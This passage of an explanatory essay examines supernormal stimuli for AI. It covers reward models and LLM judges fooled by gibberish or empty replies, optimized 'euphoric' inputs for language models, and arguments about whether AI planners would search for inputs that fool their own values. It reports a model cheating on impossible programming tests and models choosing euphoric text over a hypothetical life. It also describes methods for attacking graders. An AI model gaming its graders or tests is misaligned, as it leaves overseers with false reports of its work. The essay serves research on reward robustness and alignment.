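Longer answers leave more room for oddity, just as small contributions from many pixels can add up in an image. Christian and colleagues also ran a search that swapped tokens one at a time, guided by the gradient of the Gemma-based model's score. For the same one-word question, three tokens that spelled "LIFE" with some formatting marks scored 9.45, more than twice as much as the best single token. When they dropped the one-word requirement, the best string scored 9.68. It mixed references to authentic love, the beauty of imperfection and cheerful good wishes to a friend, with hardly any grammar.

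The researchers call such strings linguistic "superstimuli", by analogy with the images that people make from vision networks. The label fits because the string combines many things that people like in an answer. But the researchers didn't compare it with the best of many well-written answers, so it may not be supernormal in the strict sense. A short, warm reply with the same formatting might score just as high.

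### Empty and incoherent text

Developers also use ordinary language models as judges, asking them whether an answer is correct or how good it is. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested several such judges on replies with no content. On some tests, GPT-4o accepted a lone punctuation mark as a correct answer up to 35% of the time. Two large open models accepted a stock phrase that introduces reasoning, with none following it, in 60 to 90% of cases.

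These judges were settling a factual question, so accepting an empty reply was an error, not a matter of taste. Such phrases usually come before a worked solution, and the judges probably responded to that cue without checking that a solution followed. A chick that pecks at a bare red patch does something similar. But an empty reply is supernormal only if the judge rates it above a full correct answer, and accepting both doesn't show that.

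Sometimes the training labels are wrong. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a dataset item in which a user asked a simple yes-or-no question. One answer was a correct "no", and the other was a jumble of unrelated questions. In the dataset's reference labels, the correct answer scored 2 and the jumble scored 4, apparently because the jumble was longer. A model that accurately learned from many labels like this would prefer long nonsense.

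The most extreme case is in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a language model to attack a reward model, using the reward model's score as the only feedback. The attacking model's output did not have to be readable, and there was no penalty for drifting from its original behavior. The main target was the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. For comparison, the researchers also had the target score GPT-5's answers to the same 100 questions.

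GPT-5's answers scored 17.48 on average. The attacker's gibberish, a mixture of repeated code terms and fragments of several languages, averaged 43.78, and all 800 samples outscored GPT-5's answer to the same question. With the average gap of 26.3 points, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that a person would prefer GPT-5's answer once in about 260 billion comparisons. On a second reward model, built on a different language model, 93% of the same method's samples outscored GPT-5's answers.

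The reward model gives low scores to almost all gibberish, but a search can find rare exceptions. Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never beat GPT-5, and the attacker's output averaged −18.15 before training. It is slightly uncertain whether the exceptions exceed the natural maximum, because Zhang and colleagues compared each sample with one good answer, not with the best of thousands. In their published examples, though, GPT-5's answers scored at most about 31.

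This gibberish does not obviously exaggerate any real cue. When the researchers cut a related set of attacks short, the first seven eighths of each text averaged only about 7 points, and the last eighth raised the score above 30. If each fragment had added a little, the score should have climbed steadily. The sudden jump looks more like a by-product of how the network processes the whole text. Still, the attacker was rewarded only for the complete text, so its training did not favor earlier parts that scored well on their own.

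The reward model seems to misread the text rather than prefer it, but the experiment doesn't settle this. The model was built from a language model that could presumably recognize gibberish if asked. A researcher could check whether its inner layers still represent the text as nonsense, as Fort and Lakshminarayanan did with altered photographs. The researcher could also state in the question that the reply is meaningless and see whether the score falls. If the layers represented the text as nonsense and the score stayed high, "misread" would be the wrong word, because the fault would lie in how the model turns that representation into a score.

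A language model would be unlikely to write such text after normal training, because its starting version would almost never produce it and the penalty for drifting from that version would be very large. The gibberish came from an unrestrained search for the highest score, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' summaries came from a language model trained with too weak a penalty.

### Hardening a reward model

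Adversarial training made image classifiers more robust, and Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, adapted it to text. Text has no counterpart to the rule that a slightly altered cat is still a cat, so they used a second reward model to help identify bad answers. They trained an attacking language model to write answers that the target scored above its average for the question, and rewarded it for

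r₁(answer) − λ r₂(answer)

where r₁ is the target's score, r₂ is the second model's score, and λ is usually above 1. The attacker therefore looked for answers that the target scored highly and the second model scored very low.

The method succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest of which has 340 billion parameters. For example, the models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

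Bukharin and colleagues also ran a version of Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a large reward model (the gold model) standing in for people. The target and the second model had learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random order of the data. For every test question, the attacker still found an answer that the target scored above average and the gold model ranked among the worst. Ordinary overoptimization produced such an answer for about 1% of the questions.

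The target's mistakes didn't come from the comparisons themselves, since a second model trained on the same comparisons didn't make them. They resemble the adversarial examples that Nakkiran made to fool one image classifier and no other. The result also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's second step, because it shows that two reward models trained on identical comparisons can disagree completely about unusual text. But the attacker looked for disagreements, so the result doesn't show how common they are.

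To fix the reward model they had attacked, the researchers paired about 1,000 successful attacks with ordinary answers, marked the ordinary answers as better, and trained a new reward model on these pairs plus the original data. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models could then train against the new reward model for three times as many steps before they began to exploit it, and the resulting language models were better. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* similarly presents judges that resist empty replies better than all the others tested.

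These results support the view that only perception is brittle, since better training removed many of the strange high scores. They also partly answer the objection that adversarial training needs a correct label for every altered input, because an answer is usually bad when two reward models disagree strongly about it. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 for the attacker's texts, but only −0.05 for ordinary answers.

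The method can't find errors that both models share. If people chose longer answers too often, or rejected most texts that mentioned a minority group, every reward model trained on their choices would learn the same bias, and the two scores would agree. Hardening should therefore remove by-products more easily than exaggerations, much as adversarial training did with pictures.

It is also limited to the kinds of text the attacker can write. Bukharin and colleagues' attacker wrote more or less readable language. Zhang and colleagues later searched outside that range and found gibberish, which they suggest adding to the training data next. That may work as well as the first two rounds did, or new failures may keep appearing, as they did with Nguyen and colleagues' digit classifier, which still had new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining.

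## Whether language models choose the inputs optimized to their preferences

A reward model scores text but never has to choose, so its highest-scoring inputs don't show what an AI would choose. Language models can choose, and in *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren, Kunyang Li and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety recorded choices by 56 of them, then searched for text and images that a model would choose over almost anything else. They call these inputs euphorics. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether a trained preference has supernormal stimuli.

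### From choices to a fitted utility

In *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams describes how the researchers collected the choices. They put the records of two conversations into a model's context, formatted as if the model had taken part in both, and asked which experience had made it "more happy / less sad". The conversations covered more than 300 categories, including clerical chores, creative work and abuse from users. The researchers also collected choices between pairs of images and between pairs of sounds.

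They summarized the choices by giving each option a mean utility μ and a spread σ, which measures how much its value varies from one comparison to the next. In this kind of model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose A has a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.6, and B has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.8. The square root is then 1, so the model should choose A about 84% of the time. A program adjusts all the means and spreads until the formula matches the recorded choices as well as it can. The means are the fitted utilities.

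The formula can't match circular choices, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It fitted the larger models' choices better, so those choices were more consistent. Ren and colleagues also located a zero point on the scale. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a user's good news about their life scored 2.30, help with code 0.70 and tedious work −0.33. A conversation with a user in crisis scored −1.34, and an attempt to persuade the model to break its rules scored −1.63, the lowest of all.

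A fitted utility describes a model's choices and may not correspond to anything inside the model. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple formula, to read utilities from the internal activity of twelve open models. The probe predicted 82.9% of choices, compared with 84.6% for the fitted utilities. The activity therefore contains information about the utilities, but the researchers did not alter it to see whether the choices would change.

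### How the search works

For images, activation maximization adjusts a 256-by-256-pixel picture to increase how strongly the model prefers it to other options. Ren told Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that the team optimized only for which of two options the model prefers.

A walk-through of the study, *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), reports that each search took 500 steps. For Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, an open model that reads both text and pictures, the image's score started near −2, passed the best natural image's score around step 75, and levelled off near 4.5.

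The finished images look like fine-grained noise to people. According to the Center for AI Safety, the models describe kittens, baby pandas and smiley faces in some images, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby in another, and a blue-skinned Buddha in a garden with deer and butterflies in yet another.

Text can't be adjusted in such small steps because words are discrete, so the researchers used reinforcement learning, rewarding strings that the target model preferred in hypothetical comparisons. The string for Qwen 2.5 72B lists warm sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, the smell of fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea, then ends with a series of words such as "safe" and "loved". A third kind of euphoric, the soft prompt, is a list of numbers fed into the model in place of words.

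The same search can run in reverse to produce inputs that a model strongly avoids. The Center for AI Safety made a limited number of these to check its measurements, but advises against scaling up this work without broad agreement among researchers.

### What the images did

The researchers had the models rank 30 images and 644 written descriptions together. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that euphoric images ranked above 97 to 100% of the descriptions, including those of a cure for cancer and the end of world hunger. An image at the bottom of that range would rank below about 19 descriptions. The ranking compares pictures with sentences, so a model might rank a picture above a sentence about curing cancer because it likes looking at the picture more than reading the sentence, even if it doesn't care more about the picture than about the cure.

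Measures that the search had not targeted also rose. The models' ratings of their own happiness went from 5.3 to 6.5 on a scale of 1 to 7, and the tone of their free writing became more positive by 0.48 on the researchers' measure. The share of the researchers' standard test conversations that counted as positive rose from 79.3% to 96.3%. The models showed no meaningful loss of ability on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, conversation, programming and following instructions.

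In the experiment closest to a real choice, a model faced four options with nothing to tell them apart. Each led to a different pool of images:

- euphoric images
- natural images that the model liked
- natural images that it disliked
- images optimized to be avoided

The model had to try every option once and could then choose freely. After each choice, it saw an image from the corresponding pool. A model choosing at random would pick the euphoric images in a quarter of the rounds. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B picked them in 82% of 100 rounds, Qwen 3 VL 32B in 78% and Qwen 2.5 VL 32B in 61%.

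This is roughly the experiment that seems to be missing for monkeys. It controls for novelty because the images optimized to be avoided are just as strange as the euphoric ones, so the models were not choosing static for its oddness. They learned which option led to the optimized images and went back to it, which no classifier can do.

### Kittens or static

The models' descriptions suggest that a model may choose the static again because it mistakes it for kittens, much as a duck flies down to a decoy it mistakes for another duck.

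Misidentification alone can't explain the preference, because on Qwen 2.5 VL 72B the optimized image scored above every natural image in the comparison. The model may mistakenly see more pleasant things in the image than an ordinary photograph contains. One euphoric description includes kittens, pandas, peacocks, hearts and smiley faces. Or the image may partly bypass what the model perceives and act directly on whatever produces the choice. The scores fit both explanations.

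The Center for AI Safety treats the changes in the other measures as evidence that they all reflect one underlying thing. That may be right, but the underlying thing could be a mistaken belief about what the image shows. A model that mistook an image for a laughing baby would probably also report a good mood and write more cheerfully. The ability tests don't rule this out, because they show only that the images cause no general confusion, and a model could misidentify an image without losing its other abilities.

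A simple experiment would separate some of these possibilities. The model describes the euphoric image, and the researcher adds that description and a real picture matching it to the ranking as separate options. If the matching picture ranks as high as the euphoric image, the content the model perceives accounts for the appeal. If the euphoric image still ranks much higher, something else contributes.

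*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* also reports that an image optimized for one model had little or no effect on another, whereas ordinary adversarial examples often fool several networks. In this respect the euphoric images are more like the examples that Nakkiran made to fool a single network, and they are probably closer to by-products of one model's arithmetic than to exaggerations of something all models have learned to prefer. The second model might detect only static, or it might recognize the kittens but have no preference for them. Asking it to describe the image would show which explanation is right.

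### Text that the model can read

The text euphorics are much harder to misperceive, because their words mean what they appear to mean and a language model can explain them. Even so, the Center for AI Safety reports that in contrived settings models chose the euphoric string over saving a human life. Its newsletter calls such preferences "alien to human values" and gives the example of models that favour a cosy afternoon over a cure for cancer.

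If a model understands both options and still picks the string describing the afternoon, correcting its perception won't change the choice. Such a choice supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument more than the images do. The string looks like an exaggeration rather than a by-product, because it combines more pleasant things than most real afternoons do, much as the red rod combined several features that gull chicks peck at. Christian and colleagues' search against a reward model produced a similar result, a string full of love and good wishes.

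The meaning of the choice is less clear. The comparison was hypothetical, so no life was at stake. The answer may also depend heavily on the question. Someone asked which would make them happier could honestly name an afternoon with friends over rescuing a stranger, and would still save the stranger. A model asked to compare two passages might pick the one that is more pleasant to read.

The exact wording may also matter, because the search selected for whatever raised the preference, whether or not it worked through the meaning. A researcher could check this by rewriting the string in plain prose with the same content. If the model preferred ordinary options to the rewritten version, much of its preference for the original string came from the wording.

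Neither experiment on euphorics shows a model that knows what an optimized input is and acts to get it. In the image experiment, the model's choice determined what it saw, but the model may have been wrong about what it was seeing. In the text experiment, the choice had no effect, although the model could hardly have been wrong about the content.

### Whether models give anything up for a euphoric

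A strong preference should also persist when satisfying it requires a sacrifice. In the four-option experiment, models that chose the euphoric images gave up only the sight of the other pictures. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* also reports offering euphoric images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests. Compliance was highest with this offer and lowest under a threat of unpleasant images, but the effect was usually no more than 10 percentage points and mostly below 5. Training to refuse such requests may have outweighed the reward. Still, a larger effect might be expected from a stimulus that models supposedly prefer to the end of world hunger.

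A LessWrong post, *AI emotions and aligned behavior*, tested the published euphoric text as an incentive for good behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro received 20 easy programming problems with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and was told to pass "by any means necessary". It cheated successfully in 83 of 100 attempts. That number rose to 99 when the prompt included a promise of more such text for *not* cheating, and to 97 when it included a threat of unpleasant text for cheating.

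The promise and the threat had the same effect, so the pleasantness of the text probably doesn't explain it. The author suspects that any mention of cheating suggested it to the model. This can't be the full explanation, because a third prompt also mentioned cheating and lowered the rate to 67%. That prompt warned that some tests might be impossible and asked the model for its most correct solution instead.

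The experiment is weak evidence against euphorics in general. The search had optimized the string for a Qwen model, not for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The prompt also quoted the string in full, so the model received the reward before starting the task. A fair test would optimize the text for the model under study, keep it out of the task prompt, and expose the model to it beforehand so that the model's choice could reflect the text's effect.

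### Edits that keep the picture realistic

A different search produces images that look much less alien. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose from pictures on a user's behalf. They started with 100 images each of products, houses, job candidates and hotels. They then had an image editor change how each one looked, with instructions not to change the product, house, person or hotel itself.

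Their most successful method, on average, ran a contest between two edited versions:

1. Gemini 3 Flash compared the versions three times, each time in both orders, and gave reasons. The program discarded a verdict that changed with the order.
2. A language model used those reasons to write several new editing instructions for the losing version.
3. The best of the resulting images replaced the loser, and the contest began again.
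4. The search stopped when neither version clearly won.

Nine models then chose between original and edited images. Editing an image once with a request to make it more appealing raised the probability that a model chose it by about 0.2 to 0.4. The two better search methods often added another 0.1 to 0.3. Hotel rooms gained plants, warmer light and more luxurious furniture. The search set houses at twilight, tidied their surroundings, and put job candidates in formal clothes.

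In an online experiment, people also tended to prefer the edited pictures. They chose the original in about 29% of its comparisons, the version after one edit in 59%, and the version from the contest in 66%. Gemini 3 Flash had judged every search, but models from other companies favoured the results too. The euphoric images did not transfer between models in this way, which suggests that the failure comes from searching over raw pixels and not from model preferences in general. A search limited to believable pictures finds cues that appeal to many models and to people.

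These pictures are more like the widowbird's lengthened tail than like static, but it is unclear whether they are supernormal. Cherep and colleagues compared each picture with other versions of the same thing, not with the most attractive photographs available. Some edits may also have given the models a good reason to choose differently, since better furniture makes a better hotel room. The researchers acknowledge that presentation and substance can be hard to separate.

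They also tried to remove the influence of presentation by having an image model even out lighting, background and similar details before the choice. Three rounds of this brought the choices closer to 50–50 but did not remove the advantage. This is a little like a correction, except that it changes the pictures instead of telling the model about the edits. A model that knew might discount the edits, or might still prefer the room with the plants.

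### Feeling, preference, judgment or role-play

Ren and colleagues describe what they measured as functional pleasure and pain, meaning states that play the part of pleasure and pain in a system's behaviour, whether or not anything feels them. Williams argues that the data don't establish even this. Models do have internal states that vary systematically with what they read, but such states could be several other things:

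- a preference, which ranks options without being pleasant or unpleasant
- a value judgment, such as that a conversation went well or a request was improper
- a belief about feelings, including feelings the model attributes to someone else
- part of a role, as when an actor keeps track of a character's pain

Asking a model "which one made you more happy" presupposes that it can be happy, so the question may lead it to play a character who is. Jeff Sebo, who directs a centre for the study of minds and ethics at New York University, raised the same possibility with Gioino.

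Ren and colleagues also gave models a tool for ending a conversation, and models used it more in conversations with low fitted utility, though this pattern was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams points out that the pattern has a simpler explanation. A model that has learned which topics are improper might end those conversations and also report that they made it sad. In the four-option experiment, the options led to pictures and did not act directly on the model's internal state, so Williams thinks euphorics are more like superstimuli than drugs.

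Much of this criticism doesn't affect Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about strange preferences, which requires an AI to choose the strange option but not to enjoy it. A preference alone would be enough, and a value judgment might be too, if it determines what the AI does.

Role-play matters more, because the choice might belong to a character the model is playing, and an input that is supernormal for one character could be dull for another. Williams proposes switching a model between characters, such as a philosopher and an estate agent, to see whether its apparent pleasures change too. Williams cites a study by Gilg and colleagues, which found that preferences between tasks do depend on the character.

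Gilg and colleagues also changed a model's internal activity along a direction that tracked its preferences, and could make it choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. But removing that direction left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and the method had no effect in a larger model. The direction is therefore at most part of what determines the model's choices, and a search that maximized it might not find the input the model would choose.

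*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more confident about measurement. It argues that good empirical work on such states is possible and proposes three tests for when it is right to attribute one to a model. It responds to earlier sceptics, but not specifically to Williams.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, November 2026) bears more directly on the criticisms. Berg and Kaiser aimed to influence a model's choice without giving it any pleasant or unpleasant words. They compared the model's internal activity on passages about states such as contentment and distress, and extracted a pattern that separates good states from bad. The model then wrote short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". Berg and Kaiser fed the text back in and added the good or bad pattern only while the model processed the passages about one zone. They then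 switched the pattern off and asked the model where it wanted to continue.

Five of the seven models clearly favoured the zone with the good pattern and avoided the one with the bad pattern, more so when the pattern was stronger. They can't have been choosing based on the visible text, because it was the same in every condition and only the stored results of the model's earlier computation differed. In one family of models, the effect was almost absent at first and appeared mainly during a late stage of training that uses comparisons between answers.

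Other results fit Williams's doubts. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and it changed the model's predictions about a stranger's choice just as much. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the model treats the state as a property of the zone, not as a record of how the model felt there. That seems closer to a judgment that the zone is good than to pleasure the model feels itself.

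Berg and Kaiser also gave one model, OLMo-2-32B, tools to apply such patterns to itself or remove them. It regularly removed bad patterns, more often when they were stronger, but showed no tendency to give itself good ones. Williams had proposed a similar experiment, comparing it to an animal seeking painkillers. This result differs from that of the four-option experiment, in which models kept returning for something pleasant. However, the models were different, and a picture described as kittens may attract a model in a way that an unexplained "adjustment" doesn't.

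### How coherent the preferences are

The maximum of a fitted utility function is weak evidence of what a model prefers if the model's choices depend on how the question is worded. Ren and colleagues found that their measures agreed more closely in larger models, but the agreement was still moderate. Across 42 models, the correlation between models' ratings of single conversations and their choices between pairs averaged 0.47, so one measure accounts for about 22% of the variation in the other.

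*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) found much less coherence. Models picked 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In most versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty such as shutdown, deletion or reduced computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In one version, picking 2 brought free time. A model with a coherent preference should take the points when little is at stake and give them up once the stakes are high enough. Of 48 combinations of model and scenario, 26 showed no detectable trade-off, and only four or five (the paper's figures differ) showed a meaningfully coherent one.

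These prompts told the models that their goal was to maximize points, so a model that always picked 3 may only have been following instructions. But obedience doesn't explain why the choices shifted unstably as the severity rose in 22 of the 48 combinations. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports results somewhere between those of the two studies. The models' stated preferences often matched their behavior, but in one experiment their answers were generally inconsistent across variations of the prompts.

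The euphoric images are evidence that models have some stable preferences for a search to exploit. The search used only pairwise comparisons, yet the images also raised self-ratings and drew repeated choices, so it can't have exploited only the wording of one question. But a model may have many partial preferences that are active in different situations. A euphoric image could then dominate the model's choices among pictures and hardly influence it when it is trying to finish a piece of code.

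### Telling the model what the image is

In the four-option experiment, the models had to learn by trial where each option led. Nobody seems to have published a follow-up in which researchers tell a model what the euphoric image is and let it choose again.

A short explanation could state that the image is static, that a program adjusted it until this model preferred it, and that people see no animals in it. The model would then describe the image again and say what it expects to get by choosing that option, which would show whether it understood the explanation. To control for the model treating the explanation as a hint not to choose the image, a natural image should carry a similarly discouraging but true note, such as that a program picked the photograph because the model tends to like it.

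The options should include clear photographs of whatever the model said it saw. A model that prefers kittens should switch to the photographs once it can tell them from static. If it correctly describes the static, expects nothing further from it and still chooses it over the kittens, misperception no longer explains the choice. The experiment would be more convincing if choosing the static also required the model to give something up, such as finishing a task.

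The model already knows what the text euphorics are, so the researcher should instead make the choice real. For example, a model could choose between reading the string again and using its last permitted step to correct a mistake that would otherwise harm a user's project. Choosing the string there would be much stronger evidence of a preference than choosing it over an imaginary life.

A model that stops choosing the static after one explanation might still choose other optimized images. The original search did not account for the explanation, just as early attacks on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier did little to account for its second opinion. A researcher could repeat the search with the explanation in the prompt, looking for an image that the model prefers even when told it is static. If many such searches failed, the appeal of euphoric images would probably depend on the model's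 mistaking them for something else. If one succeeded and the model could still identify the image accurately, that image would be the first clear example of a supernormal stimulus for an AI's choices.

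## Whether an AI would search for inputs that fool its own values

In most of these experiments, something other than the system found the strange input, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the AI finding such inputs itself during ordinary planning. An AI that never looked for them could still behave well, even if the inputs its values rated highest were very strange.

### The most face-like image

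An exchange about pictures of faces illustrates the question. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, listed weaknesses in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's survival. One was about Yudkowsky's older claim that human values are fragile, so that an AI that learned them with one part missing could create a worthless future. Grace replied that faces are complicated too, yet networks trained on photographs of faces make new ones that look entirely normal, without leaving out parts such as the nose. Perhaps a network could also learn human values without losing anything important.

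Soares answered that he would take notice when the supposedly most face-like image looked human. People use face generators to make pictures that resemble the training photographs, not to find the picture that a face detector would score highest. Soares evidently expected the highest-scoring picture to look as odd as those people have found by searching for images that classifiers score highly.

Several people on the forums where this exchange continued thought Soares had changed the subject. One commenter pointed out that setting all of a generator's random input numbers to zero, their most probable value, produces an ordinary face. Another said Grace had claimed only that networks can learn complicated things without large gaps, not that a face detector would withstand an attack.

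Soares's defenders replied that an AI choosing plans by its own evaluation works differently from a face generator. Knowing which essay is most probable doesn't help you write a very good one, and for a language model the most probable essay may be a single word. You need to recognize quality reliably, even in essays unlike any you have read. One defender added that engineers avoid maximizing a detector's score because they know it gives unrealistic pictures, which was the point of the example.

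### Sampling and maximizing

One side had sampling in mind and the other had maximizing, and each was right about its own procedure. Let p(x) be the probability that a generator produces the picture x, and s(x) the score a detector gives it. Sampling produces each picture with probability p(x), so a flaw that affects one picture in a billion turns up about once in a billion samples. Maximizing returns the picture with the highest s(x), however small p(x) is. If that picture has the flaw, maximizing returns it every time.

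Many systems do something in between, and choose x with probability

q(x) = p(x) e^(s(x)/λ) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best possible result of training for a high average score with a penalty of λ on drift from p, as developers do when they train language models against reward models.

Suppose every normal face scores 10, and one picture in a billion is a patch of static that scores 20. With λ at 1, static becomes about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as common as before, but is still only one picture in 45,000. With λ at 0.5, it makes up about a third of the pictures, and with λ at 0.4, about 99%. Even with the same generator and detector, a fairly small increase in the pressure to score highly makes the system behave like a maximizer instead of a sampler.

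One of Soares's critics suggested that an AI could plan the way image generators work, by combining a model of realistic futures with a score for how good each future is. A defender of Soares objected that this keeps the results sensible only by favouring what is typical, whereas a good plan for a new problem may be very unusual. They predicted that a generator trained on every kind of picture except faces would make nightmarish faces if a classifier pushed it towards them.

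Another suggestion was to sample 10,000 possible futures and take the best. Choosing one option from N takes log₂ N bits of selection, which is about 13 bits here. If reaching an option that fools the score takes 30 bits, 13 are probably safe. But developers would need to know roughly what the limit is, and it may differ from task to task.

Faces are also an easy case because anyone can see at a glance whether a face looks right, which people can't do with a ten-year plan. A bad face is also harmless, so a generator that spoils one face in a million is still an excellent product, but an AI that makes one disastrous decision in a million may not be.

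### Turner's argument

In a series of 2022 essays, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that whether an AI would maximize its own evaluations depends on what the AI is trying to do.

Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. He compares a son who cares only about carrying out the plan she would rate highest with one who cares about working hard. At first the two sons behave alike. But as the first gets smarter, he studies how his mother judges plans. He might discover that if he scribbled certain marks on a blackboard with his head tilted at a certain angle, his model of her judgment would rate the plan ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The second son has no reason to make the marks, because making them isn't hard work.

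The marks are a supernormal stimulus for the mother's judgment, and the first son looks for them because her rating is all he wants. Turner thinks that any AI built to get the highest rating from a grader would do the same, however simple the task. Even to get it to plant flowers, its designers would need a grader that correctly judged every plan the AI could think of, including plans designed to deceive the grader. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train such a grader for an AI as capable as the grader.

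Turner objects only to an agent that treats the evaluation as its main goal. His objection doesn't apply to using a grader in training, because a developer can reward an AI for collecting diamonds without producing an AI that cares about rewards. It also doesn't apply to comparing options. Someone who thinks of five outings and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation but still wants the fun.

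In Turner's alternative account of values, a person who values candy has thousands of small learned tendencies, each active in certain situations, such as reaching for candy when they see it or planning to get some when they are hungry. If they stopped salivating at the word "candy", they would still value candy. The tendencies need not add up to a score that the person could maximize. A search for whatever made the relevant brain cells fire hardest would probably find something strange that contained no candy, and a candy lover has no reason to run that search.

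If Turner is right, an agent uses its value circuits to choose what to do and does not aim to make those circuits highly active. The input that activates them most would then be a poor guide to what the agent will pursue.

Turner adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking would actively avoid such inputs. An AI that wants diamonds, for example, could spend the next hour imagining a manipulative superintelligence that argues for some plan. It can predict that it might be convinced and gain no diamonds, so it works on its manufacturing methods instead. Turner accepts that the AI would sometimes overrate a plan by accident, and that somebody else could still deceive it.

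To see how this sort of caution can work, suppose the true values of options follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the agent's estimate of an option is e, and its errors on options of that kind have a standard deviation of σ, its best guess at the true value is e/(1 + σ²). For a familiar plan with e = 1 and σ = 0.1, the best guess is about 0.99. For a bizarre plan with e = 3 and σ = 3, it is only 0.3, so the agent should choose the familiar plan.

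But if the agent wrongly thinks that its errors on bizarre plans are only 0.5, its best guess for the bizarre plan is 2.4, and it chooses that plan. The agent's protection depends on how well it knows its own reliability, and a wide enough search will find cases where it is wrong about that. Turner answers that a sensible agent wouldn't search so widely, because it knows that wide searches tend to find its own mistakes.

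### What counts as being fooled

Critics mostly accepted that an AI built to please a grader would exploit it, but doubted that the alternative was much safer. One asked how developers would give an AI the right values. They might mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward the AI for a plan that produced the pictures. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, which led to diamonds in training, and find later that it wanted to fill the universe with clear quartz. Such an AI would search for ways to make quartz, but it would still fit Turner's description exactly, because its values would guide its search instead of being the target.

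A defender of Turner replied that every design has this problem, and that an AI built to please a grader has the added problem of wanting to trick the grader. The critic wasn't persuaded that two problems must be worse than one, because their size matters too. A grader could be imperfect and still good enough that the AI couldn't find its errors.

The same critic asked whether the two designs really differ. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that wants diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, keeps the first that raises the predicted diamond rating, and repeats this until none does. The critic thought this looked like an ordinary search for the highest rating. Turner answered that the program rates the predicted consequences of a plan. He argued that an agent that only wanted high ratings would adopt a plan that tricked it into expecting fun, while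 an agent that wanted fun would reject that plan because it wouldn't have any. The critic still couldn't find a definition that separated the two. Turner suspected that the remaining disagreement was largely about degree, and thought even the preferred design would be hard to get right.

Turner's answer works for errors of prediction, since an agent that can predict a plan's results has a reason to avoid plans that only look good. It doesn't help when the agent's own standard is odd, because an AI whose values respond to transparent rocks isn't making a mistake when it values clear quartz.

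The two can also be hard to tell apart, even for the AI. Suppose it discovers a cheaper process that leaves slight impurities in its diamonds. It runs so many factories that even a 0.001% saving is enormous, so it works out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. The AI isn't trying to fool itself, but its search for efficiency leads it to test the limits of its concept of a diamond, and its designers may have set those limits elsewhere.

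People avoid some supernormal stimuli and pursue others. Many refuse to try heroin because they predict that it would crowd out everything else they care about. The same people eat ice cream and employ food scientists to make it better. Turner's argument explains the avoidance of heroin well but not the pursuit of better ice cream, which is closer to how Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to behave.

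Berg and Kaiser let a model alter its own internal state, and it removed bad patterns but didn't give itself good ones. This is some evidence against a general urge to raise one's own evaluations, though it comes from only one model.

### Whether planning attacks an AI's values

The person who started a forum discussion in early 2023 couldn't see why an AI's values had to withstand a determined attack. They acknowledged that chatbots have hostile users, but argued that if an AI is attacking its own safety properties, its designers have surely made a serious mistake already.

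One person replied that the attacker is the AI's own planner. A typical game-playing agent has a network that rates situations, another that suggests actions, and a third that predicts what each action will lead to. A search combines them to find the actions that lead to the highest-rated situation. If the first network overrates some odd situation, the search will tend to lead there, even though it isn't designed to fool the network. Carlsmith's AI, which filters its plans through its refusals, also has such a planner. The same person made an exception for language models, which at that time mostly imitated text and didn't search for plans. Developers have since trained them with rewards to carry out long tasks, so the exception may no longer hold.

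One objection is that a planner isn't a separate agent with its own aims. On this view, an agent also learns what to think about. An agent rewarded for diamonds would learn to think about geology and manufacturing because those thoughts led to diamonds. It would have no comparable reason to start looking for loopholes in its definition of a diamond.

The defender of the planner theory replied that training may not remove the habit of looking for loopholes. Suppose the agent finds a flaw in its ratings about once every 100 training steps, and the developers take 50 steps to correct it. During those 50 steps, the habit of trying odd tricks gets high ratings. The correction stops the tricks from working, but it changes only the ratings, so nothing punishes the habit itself. The habit might therefore survive until the agent enters a new environment with new flaws. The opponent answered that more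 productive habits would meanwhile grow stronger and displace it.

Neither of them had measurements. Which habit prevails presumably depends on how often flaws appear, how quickly training corrects them, and how much the new environment differs from the old one.

### Ten worthless actions

Reinforcement learning provides some evidence, because agents trained with it choose actions by their own estimates. In a common method called Q-learning, the agent learns a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. The number estimates how much reward will follow in total. After each action, the agent moves the estimate closer to

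r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the situation it is now in, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. The maximum is over all the actions a′ it could take next.

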